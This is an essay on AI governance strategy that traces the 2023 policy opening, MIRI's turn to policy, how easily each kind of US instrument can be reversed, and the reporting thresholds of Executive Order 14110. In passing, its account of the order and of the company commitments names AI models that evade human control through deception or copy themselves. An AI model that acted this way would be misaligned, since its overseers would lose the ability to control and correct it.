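# How the 2023 opening for AI governance and the later reversals changed the case for policy work

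## Technical work, policy work and the idea of a policy window

AI governance is the effort to shape the laws, institutions and agreements under which companies build and release artificial intelligence. It was a small, mostly academic field until November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public. Within little more than a year, the United States had issued an executive order on AI, the United Kingdom had hosted an international summit on AI safety, and the European Union had agreed on the outline of a comprehensive AI law. Many people who feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe left technical research for policy, or advised others to.

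Much of what they worked for did not last. In September 2024 the governor of California vetoed a closely watched bill on the most capable models. In January 2025 a new president revoked the executive order, and by June his administration had renamed the government institute that tested such models. In 2026 a series of AI incidents and a congressional election brought safety back onto the agenda in Washington. Strategists (the researchers, funders and organisation leaders who argue publicly about where effort against AI risk should go) have to decide how this record should affect the division of effort between technical and policy work.

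### What each kind of work consists of

Technical alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The method behind ChatGPT is an example. After its initial training, a language model continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. In early 2022, researchers at OpenAI described a way to change this. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of requests, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request, and the researchers used these rankings to train a separate "reward model" to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they trained the language model by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the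 original GPT-3, even when the InstructGPT version had about a hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The method's main weakness is that it depends on human judgment, so it rewards persuasion when people cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive one. Much of the alignment research since then has tried to solve this problem.

Governance work is research, advice and advocacy aimed at the laws, institutions and agreements that constrain AI developers. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, defines the field more broadly to include norms and processes, but the money and careers at issue here have gone mostly into laws and institutions. Utah's House Bill 286 is an example of what this work produces. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill covered developers that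 train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold refers to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which lawmakers often use to identify frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and it would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. Governance work on such a bill includes choosing the threshold, defining an incident, finding a sponsor and answering objections. The Utah bill had a Republican sponsor and cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

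Technical work and policy work compete for the same people and donors. A researcher who can design tests for dangerous capabilities has to choose between working at an AI company, a university or a government safety institute. Donors also have to choose which kind of work to fund. Public First, a political group funded by Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei and other safety advocates, put more than $63 million into the 2026 midterm elections by its own count, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That money would have paid many alignment researchers for a year.

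Technical work and policy work still depend on each other. A law that requires safety testing is worth little if nobody knows how to test, and *Advanced AI Governance* treats the difficulty of alignment as one of the facts that determine which policies make sense. So hardly anyone argues for putting all the money and people into one field, and the disagreement is about where the next grant or the next person starting a career should go.

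The case for policy work depends largely on tractability, which is how much progress on a problem one can expect from an added unit of effort. Suppose a bill has a 20 per cent chance of passing, and one more year of skilled staff work would raise that to 22 per cent. The tractability of the work is then two percentage points per staff-year. In a year when no committee will hear the bill, the same work would barely change its chances. The tractability of policy work therefore depends heavily on when it is done, whereas a technical result generally remains usable until someone needs it.

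The value of policy work also depends on persistence, the chance that a measure, once adopted, is still in force when it is needed. If the Utah bill had passed and had even odds of surviving until the systems it was written for arrived, those two points would have been worth one. Strategists who compare policy with technical work need to estimate both quantities, and events since 2022 are relevant to both.

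### Kingdon's policy window

The idea that policy becomes possible only at certain moments comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book on how health and transport questions reached the federal government in the 1970s. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found more than 30,000 citations of Kingdon's book. Kingdon described three streams that run through a political system largely independently.

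In the problem stream, a condition that people have tolerated becomes a problem they expect government to solve. This happens when a statistic moves sharply, a disaster occurs or an existing programme visibly fails. The policy stream holds the proposals, which specialists draft, criticise and revise, often for years and without attention from anyone in power. The proposals that survive tend to be workable, affordable and consistent with prevailing values. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, pressure from interest groups and the public mood. In the November 2026 midterms, for example, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

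A policy window is the limited period in which an issue has enough attention, proposals and political will for policy to change. A crisis or an election can open one, and so can the persistence of people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, who spend years looking for a problem to which they can attach their preferred solution.

Policy windows close quickly. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon as saying that participants who miss one "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along". The chapter's example is American gun law. After a mass shooting, support for stricter laws can jump by as much as 20 per cent, but public interest usually fades within a month, and a bill takes far longer to get through Congress.

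The proposal therefore has to exist before the crisis. The Substack writer gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, applies this to AI and offers three precedents. The bank rescue of 2008 grew from a short Treasury proposal that predated the worst of the crisis. The surveillance provisions of the PATRIOT Act existed before September 2001 but lacked political support. The 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks drew on recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack of 2020 came to light. These cases are only suggestive, because all three are successes, and without a count of the prepared proposals that went nowhere they cannot show how much preparation raises the odds. As gabsherm concedes, the texts in all three also came from inside government, while most AI safety organisations are outside it.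 The field also started with a shortage of proposals. *Advanced AI Governance* found more organised work on characterising the problem than on drafting concrete policy. The Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, relays advice to funders that research on a problem alone is less likely to succeed than research tied to a proposal and to advocacy for it.

Kingdon's model explains how issues reach the agenda better than it explains how bills become law. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews attempts to fix this weakness. In one of them, Nicole Herweg and colleagues distinguish an agenda window, which produces a proposal, from a separate decision window, where party numbers and veto powers affect whether the proposal is adopted. Utah's bill got through the agenda window but not the decision window. Signé also reports Thomas Birkland's finding that disasters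 do not automatically open a window, and are more likely to do so when the cause is clear and organised groups are ready to use it.

A study by Daniel Schiff, which Signé summarises, found that public discussion of AI on social media drew Congress's attention to AI when it concerned the economy but not when it concerned ethics. Public worry may therefore lead Congress to consider AI without considering the risks that most worry strategists.

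A more basic criticism is that scholars use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on their definitions, a problem that DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge and are trying to fix. Policy windows are easy to identify in hindsight, but the model can't tell a strategist when the current one will close. Rival theories of political attention also give rather different accounts of the quiet periods between windows.

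### How hard each instrument is to undo

A short policy window favours instruments that governments can finish quickly, and a later government can quickly undo most of them. The table lists US federal instruments from the easiest to reverse to the hardest.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | By what act |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Each company that signed, for itself | Ceasing to comply |
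| Executive order | The sitting president | A new order |
| | Congress, where the order rests on power it delegated | A statute |
| Agency rule | The agency that issued it | A new rulemaking, with public comment and stated reasons |
| | Congress with the president, or over a veto | A joint resolution of disapproval, or a statute |
| Statute | Congress with the president, or over a veto | A new statute |
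| Treaty | Each party, for itself | Formal notice of withdrawal |

The newest voluntary commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists the contents of the one-page accord as internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as the Hindustan Times noted in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), though a company that missed the date would break no law.

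An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It binds federal agencies from the day it is signed, but each president is generally free to amend, repeal or replace any order, including those of predecessors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*. Congress can also cancel an order's legal effect, but a president who wants to keep the order can veto the legislation.

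Agency rules last longer because the procedure for making them also governs their removal. An agency that wants to rescind a rule must usually publish the proposal, take comments and explain the change, and courts review the explanation about as strictly as they would for a new rule. Congress can act faster under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which gives it 60 days to use special procedures against a rule. If both houses pass a resolution and the president signs it, the rule has "no force or effect", in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026). The agency then cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless a later law authorises it, as the Government Accountability Office explains in *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*, so a rule lost this way is harder to bring back than one the agency itself withdrew. Rules that an administration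 completes in its last months are the most exposed, because the next Congress gets a new period to review them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS* explains that a president can easily revoke orders but cannot repeal a statute alone. Repealing a statute takes the same votes as passing one. Lau and colleagues give Democrats 56 of 100 seats in the incoming Senate and at least 259 of 435 in the House. Those majorities fall short of the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster, and well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. A new AI law would therefore need Republican votes, and once passed it would have the same protection against repeal.

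State AI laws are also vulnerable to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The administration has since tried to preempt state laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute", as Broadband Breakfast noted in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Whether such weak instruments can displace state law is disputed. State legislatures can also replace their own laws, as Colorado's did in May 2026 when it substituted a milder act for its 2024 AI act.

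Treaties come last on the list, with a reservation. They are the hardest instrument to make, since two-thirds of the Senate must consent, and no single government can end one for the others. But a single country may find it easier to leave a treaty than to repeal an ordinary law. In 2002 George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after giving Russia six months' notice, without a Senate vote, and in 1979 the Supreme Court had declined to stop Jimmy Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan. Treaties still rank where they do because the other parties stay bound to one another and can impose consequences on a country that leaves, and because any domestic statute that puts a treaty into effect stays in force until Congress repeals it.

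### Timeline, November 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill on frontier models |
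| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 3 June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| 1 July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws |
| 29 September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws |
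| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win control of both chambers of Congress |
| 3 December 2026 | The administration and the signatories set dates for the accord's controls |

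## How the opening of 2023 came about and drew strategists into policy

Less than six months after ChatGPT's release, the British prime minister was discussing AI with the heads of three companies that build it, and American senators were asking one of those executives how Congress should regulate his product. Most of the steps in between took place within ten weeks in spring 2023, after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 in March.

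### Ten weeks in spring 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, came first. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories also wanted longer-term measures, including a dedicated regulator, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, audits, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed within a week, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The computer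 scientist Yoshua Bengio was first on the Institute's own list of prominent signatories. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met four chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Biden joined briefly. According to the White House (2023), they discussed the need for companies to be more open about their systems, for ways to evaluate the safety of those systems, and for protection against malicious actors. The executives committed to little beyond further talks. The official summary lists risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but does not mention extinction.

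Witnesses at the Senate hearing of 16 May made more specific requests, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record, shows how much these requests differed. Altman suggested that the government license and test models above a capability threshold, and he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for global rules. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the danger to people is greatest, rather than regulation of the technology itself. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a Cabinet-level AI organisation, an international agency, and access for independent scientists before companies release their systems, on the model of clinical trials. Four senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

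Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened it with a recording of his own cloned voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He told the witnesses that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now had to do better on AI. Senator Richard Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. The next day, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, repeated Blumenthal's point about social media in comments that CNAS (2023) published.

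Rishi Sunak met Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic in London on 24 May. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", meaning threats to humanity's survival. The executives agreed to work with a new government taskforce that had £100 million in initial funding. Sunak's government did not propose to regulate their companies, and described its approach as deliberately "agile".

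Six days later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories, along with Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and notes that nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Ted Lieu, a member of Congress. Unlike the pause letter, which carried a page of demands, the statement made none, so company leaders could sign it without agreeing to do anything. The organisers wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction* that they hoped to bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people regard as acceptable in public debate.

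### Why the field was unprepared

Some of those who had worried longest about AI were unhappy with how little they had prepared. In mid-2023 a long-time reader of LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of alignment, asked there, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* The poster wanted to know why nobody had spent the previous decade training spokespeople, writing accessible material and placing people in policy jobs.

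Several commenters blamed an old view of how advanced AI would arrive. In the early 2000s, many people expected a brilliant individual to build it in a basement and the system to then rapidly improve itself. If that had been right, the public and regulators would have had little to act on. Few people expected ordinary users and governments to take an interest in AI years before it reached human level.

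Others said there had been too few people. One former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute recalled a discussion there in about 2019 on the growing hostility between researchers in "AI ethics" and those in "AI safety". He thought it might well get much worse once AI risk became mainstream. He suggested, among other things, helping people from each camp visit the other's conferences and writing papers that explained the concerns in the other camp's language, but nobody had time. He still thought his colleagues had made the right choices, since one of them was writing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk that people at the United Nations later read.

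LessWrong's culture had also discouraged outreach. A 2022 contest for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk caused a row on the forum because it looked too much like political advocacy. One of the contest's organisers thought the forum's norms against advocacy had put off people who wanted to do that kind of work.

One commenter disputed the premise, arguing that public communication had gone well since ChatGPT: newspapers were sympathetic, polls showed the public was receptive, and the British government was paying for safety research. On this view, only those who thought humanity needed a strict international treaty had reason to speak of failure. The objection has force on attention but is weaker on proposals, which in Kingdon's model have to exist before a window opens. A commenter at an industry laboratory thought his own plan of advising decision-makers had worked, but admitted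 that he would have wanted more "huge asks" ready if he had foreseen how suddenly things would change.

The best evidence of that shortage comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded research and practical work in the field since well before ChatGPT (*Our AI governance grantmaking so far*). In April 2023 he published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser 2023) because many people had been asking him for such a list. He proposed licences for frontier models and for large clusters of chips, stringent testing, some of it by independent auditors, incident reporting, clearer liability, stronger information security and a way to shut down large training runs in an emergency. To his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of the twelve in enough detail to implement at once, though experts had begun to draft most of them. The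 field therefore had few finished proposals when the opening came.

### Two reasons for moving into policy

Strategists turned to policy in this period for different reasons, and those reasons affect how each should respond when policy work becomes harder.

Some strategists moved into policy because they saw an opportunity. In February 2023, a month before the pause letter, Karnofsky (2023) announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he would step back from running the foundation's grantmaking to work directly on AI safety. He planned to start with safety standards, under which AI companies would agree not to build or release systems that a systematic evaluation had found too dangerous. Companies would enforce the standards on themselves at first, and government regulation might follow. The reason he gave was that some laboratories were showing significant interest.

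Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had made a similar bet earlier. In the LessWrong thread he wrote that he did substantially less technical work in 2022 to write for experts and the public, because he expected a flood of interest. He thought language models would soon perform well enough for Google to see them as a threat to its search engine, and he had noticed a good deal of anxiety about AI at a party of well-connected people before ChatGPT came out. He also held back a finished paper for months until GPT-4 was released.

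Muehlhauser's reasoning was similar. By April 2023 he had a list of twelve policy ideas that he tentatively favoured. About two years earlier, he had written that it was hard to identify policy goals that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. He did not say that technical research was failing, and one of his twelve ideas was more government funding for it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the clearest case of the opposite motive. Founded in 2000, it was one of the first organisations to work on alignment. In January 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research (MIRI, 2024). Its main policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to impose a halt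 later. MIRI's leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. They thought the policy effort was unlikely to succeed too, but preferred it because every other plan they knew of seemed worse.

MIRI's history partly separates its two motives for turning to policy, which were pessimism about alignment research and the political opening of 2023. In December 2020 it said that its main research push had "largely failed". It then spent two years looking for better plans without turning to policy, because an enforceable international agreement looked even harder than alignment. The public response changed in 2023. An article in *TIME* by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most-read page for a week. At a Senate forum attended by MIRI's chief executive,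 Malo Bourgon, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking those present how likely they thought it was that AI would lead to doomsday. This opening gave MIRI a plan after two years without one. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains the shift by saying that MIRI had less hope for alignment and relatively more for intergovernmental agreements.

People who moved into policy because of the opportunity lose most of their reason to stay once it is gone. MIRI's position depends less on events in Washington, because policy only has to remain more promising than research that MIRI considers nearly hopeless. Evidence of real progress in alignment would do more to change its conclusion. A commenter on MIRI's announcement acknowledged that without the premise that alignment would come too late, he would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

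Many readers disputed that premise. One commenter argued that very few people had tried original approaches to alignment and most of them shared the same background assumptions, so slow progress was weak evidence that the problem was intractable. The commenter gave the example of physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein's breakthrough came quickly. The same commenter worried about the growing push toward policy and wanted more people to work out their own approaches to alignment. Another commenter, responding to the Effective Altruism Forum copy of MIRI's post, accepted the reasoning but doubted whether staff hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about alignment could switch to outreach.

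MIRI was also divided internally, and Lisa Thiergart dissented from the decision in a footnote to the announcement. She thought MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term was in research, and that it should focus that research on questions regulators would need answered, such as how to base safety standards on sound measurements. Her proposal avoids some of the competition between the two fields, because such research would be useful to a company or a standards body even if no law passed.

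Muehlhauser and MIRI also differed on what to ask for. He left new global institutions off his list because he had yet to see a proposal he expected to be feasible and effective, and he guessed that the United States should act first and persuade others to follow. MIRI regarded a worldwide halt as the minimum that would work. Both thought policy deserved more effort, but a strategist's estimate of its tractability depends heavily on which policy is meant, because licensing one country's largest developers is far easier than stopping developers everywhere.

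### What opened the window

At the time, some people credited the opening to ChatGPT, which let anyone try the technology. Others credited the open letters, and still others credited people who had worked quietly in and around government for years.

There is strong evidence that the demonstration was necessary. Senator Josh Hawley, the senior Republican at the May hearing, said "we couldn't have had this hearing" a year earlier, because the technology had not yet entered public consciousness. The other two supposed causes had been present before without this effect. Many AI researchers had endorsed the Asilomar principles, a 2017 call for careful planning around advanced AI, but no comparable surge of political attention followed. Policy specialists concerned about AI had been moving to Washington since about 2015, according to the LessWrong thread. Better models were not enough on their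 own either, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 impressed people who followed AI but went unnoticed by almost everyone else. Public access seems to have mattered at least as much as capability.

The demonstration does less to explain why politicians began to talk about extinction. Blumenthal was most worried about lost jobs. At the hearing he read out an old remark of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on employment. This fits Schiff's finding that economic concerns about AI reach Congress more easily than ethical ones. A few months later Schumer was asking witnesses for their probability of doomsday. The extinction statement is an obvious candidate for what changed the subject, and MIRI thought that it and the public warnings by Hinton and Bengio had been pivotal.

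The British record complicates this account. Sunak and the three executives mentioned "existential threats" in their joint statement six days before the extinction statement appeared, so the extinction statement cannot have prompted the wording. The pause letter might have, since it preceded all the meetings and its signatories had warned of losing "control of our civilization". But the executives could also have raised the matter themselves, as all three signed the extinction statement the following week. The pause letter is also hard to separate from the demonstration, because its organisers were responding to GPT-4, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*.

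There is better evidence that insiders shaped the content of policy than that they shaped its timing. One commenter in the LessWrong thread, who had lived in Washington for about a year and a half, knew 10 to 20 people working on AI policy full-time or mainly for its sake, most of them since before 2022. He credited this group with successes in restricting China's supply of advanced chips. The United States imposed major chip export controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, so such measures did not depend on a public opening. But they also had a national-security rationale, so it is hard to say how much people worried about AI risk contributed. The same commenter thought that Washington specialists typically put the chance of extinction at between 0.5 and 10 per cent, against more than 30 per cent on LessWrong, and that they therefore cared more about measures that would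 also do good if no catastrophe came. Given those views, they are unlikely to have been the main force behind the new talk of extinction.

The proposals suggest prior work. The pause letter in March, Muehlhauser's list in April and Altman's and Marcus's testimony in May overlap heavily on oversight of the most capable models, outside audits and testing. Muehlhauser wrote that none of his ideas were original to him. But shared ideas can spread through published papers as well as through insiders, and a senator who heard the same proposal from several sources could notice it without a well-placed adviser.

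Dated records could settle more of this than argument can. If the White House and Downing Street had begun to arrange their meetings before 22 March, the pause letter did not prompt those meetings. Drafts of speeches and bills would show whether language about catastrophic risk was added after a letter, after a company briefing, or by a staff member who had held the view for years. Comparing countries would also help, because ChatGPT reached most of them at about the same time, while specialists in AI risk were concentrated in a few capitals. A government that took up extinction risk without any such specialists would be evidence against the insider explanation. Interviews with officials are the easiest evidence to collect but probably the least reliable, since advisers and campaigners both have reason to claim credit.

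The evidence so far suggests that ChatGPT did the most to draw attention to AI, and the letters probably helped direct some of that attention toward extinction risk. Some of the proposals then put to governments came from insiders and earlier research. Donors cannot fund another ChatGPT, and without one, more spending on letters or advisers may produce little political change. Preparation is still useful for when attention arrives for other reasons, as it did in 2023, when too few finished proposals were ready.

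### Doubts about how long it would last

Few strategists writing in 2023 expected steady progress. Muehlhauser observed in April that the political landscape "sometimes shifts rapidly and unexpectedly". He was arguing against dismissing ambitious proposals, but his observation applies equally to losing support. In the LessWrong thread, one person predicted that a presidential candidate would take up AI in 2024. Someone replied that a promise that polls well won't necessarily become policy, because a consultant may have come up with it without asking the experts who will later have to carry it out.

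The people warning about AI drew suspicion at once. On the day the extinction statement came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Company heads had signed the statement, which gave it authority but also let critics argue that the industry was advertising its own power. Opponents could also point to the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had supported work on AI risk and which had held a large stake in Anthropic. One commenter thought the collapse had seriously damaged the field's most powerful advocates among insiders but left them enough credibility to work with.

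Another participant in the thread came closer to predicting the opposition that later formed. He thought an openly anti-AI movement could win millions of supporters and still lose to a smaller, more powerful elite, because chief executives, military leaders and officials in every country were saying they needed AI. Others worried that success would do harm, and one called every new recruit to AI safety a liability, especially a clever or powerful one. If people had followed that kind of advice, even fewer would have been available to help in 2023.

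At the start of 2024, with President Biden's executive order on AI in force and the Bletchley summit just past, Thiergart doubted that substantial regulation would come within one to three years. She expected more from influencing the laboratories and building a scientific consensus. By that December, Leicht's *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) already described the policy window as too small for advocates' ambitions.

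A commenter on MIRI's announcement warned that MIRI could hurt its credibility by basing its public case on alignment being extremely hard. If the next few years brought progress that was real, or that looked real to most people, MIRI and its allies might lose the credibility they would need to warn about anything else. Two other commenters replied that MIRI should state its view regardless, and that if alignment turned out to be easier, people should trust MIRI less on other subjects too.

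## Executive Order 14110 from signature to revocation

In the Biden administration's first agreement with AI developers, on 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists in full. The companies would test new models, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or the ability to copy themselves. They would share information about risks and guard their unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who steals them run it). They would also reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated images and sound, and publish each model's capabilities and limits. Finally, they would study social harms such as bias and apply AI to problems such as cancer.

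The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then on the market. A company could therefore keep them without changing any product it already sold. Nobody outside the companies had the power to check whether they kept their promises. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments an "important bridge to government action".

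*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, later scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for the security of model weights was only 17 per cent. A company may protect its weights well and say nothing about it, so the low score could partly reflect secrecy. Outsiders can't tell whether it does, and a law that required companies to report to the government would have dealt with this problem.

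### What the order required of developers

President Biden signed the order 101 days after the first companies made their promises. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) sets out eight principles, on safety, competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and international cooperation. Most of its provisions instructed federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also affected private companies by directing the Secretary of Commerce to place duties on them.

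A president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to do that. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps presidents make sure American industry can supply the country's defence. One of its provisions lets the president demand reports and records from companies, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what industry can do for national defence. The provision does not let the government stop a training run or a release, and section 4.2 did not require developers to get a licence.

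The duty applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order's examples were models that help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, that find and exploit software flaws automatically, or that evade human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

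These companies had to tell the government about current and planned training runs, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected the runs and weights from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until NIST issued it, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software exploits, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication, but a company that had run none had nothing to report.

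### Where the thresholds lay

Nobody can tell before training whether a model will be dangerous, so the order used training compute as a proxy for danger. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as protein or DNA sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

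A common rule of thumb estimates the compute of a training run:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. For each parameter, processing one token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Training a model with one trillion (10¹²) parameters therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² operations per token and reaches the threshold of 10²⁶ operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 238 trillion tokens, far more text than developers were using at the time.

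The result depends on how one counts operations. Commerce later specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two. If companies could have counted the pair as one, they could have trained the trillion-parameter model on about 33 trillion tokens before having to report it.

The order also covered computing clusters, because a company needs the hardware before it can train the model. Owners had to report the existence, location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, if its machines were in one data centre and had fast enough connections. At full speed, such a cluster performs 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or less than 12 days. Real training runs use much less than the theoretical maximum, and at 40 per cent of it the same number of operations would take about 29 days.

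Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used to train AI models, has found no model released while the order was in force that exceeded its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The first model above the threshold in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, the month after the revocation. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, used about a third of the threshold. It estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, but labels this figure speculative and thinks the true one could be above or below the threshold. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

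The order probably applied to at least one company, xAI. Companies had to report training runs they were planning or carrying out, and a run of Grok-3's size takes weeks or months, so much of its training probably took place while the duty still existed. Commerce had promised to keep such reports confidential, so the public record does not show what xAI told the government, if anything. Epoch AI's figures are outside estimates, pieced together from remarks about costs and numbers of chips. The reports would have given officials the companies' own numbers instead.

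The lower limit, for models trained on biological data, mattered sooner. ESM3, a protein model announced in June 2024, was trained with about 10²⁴ operations, ten times that limit. But the order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data and usable in many contexts, which describes a specialised protein model poorly. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* pointed to possible gaps in how the order treated such models, and in September 2024 Commerce was still planning a separate survey for them.

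### Tasks, deadlines and an unfinished rule

The order gave agencies many tasks, most of them with a deadline counted from the day of signature. These are some of the tasks most relevant to catastrophic risk:

| Responsible body | Task | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Require reports from developers and owners of large clusters | 90 |
| Commerce | Propose a rule making US cloud providers report large training runs by foreign customers | 90 |
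| Homeland Security | Assess how AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 180 |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA | 180 |
| NIST | Write guidelines for safe development and red-teaming | 270 |
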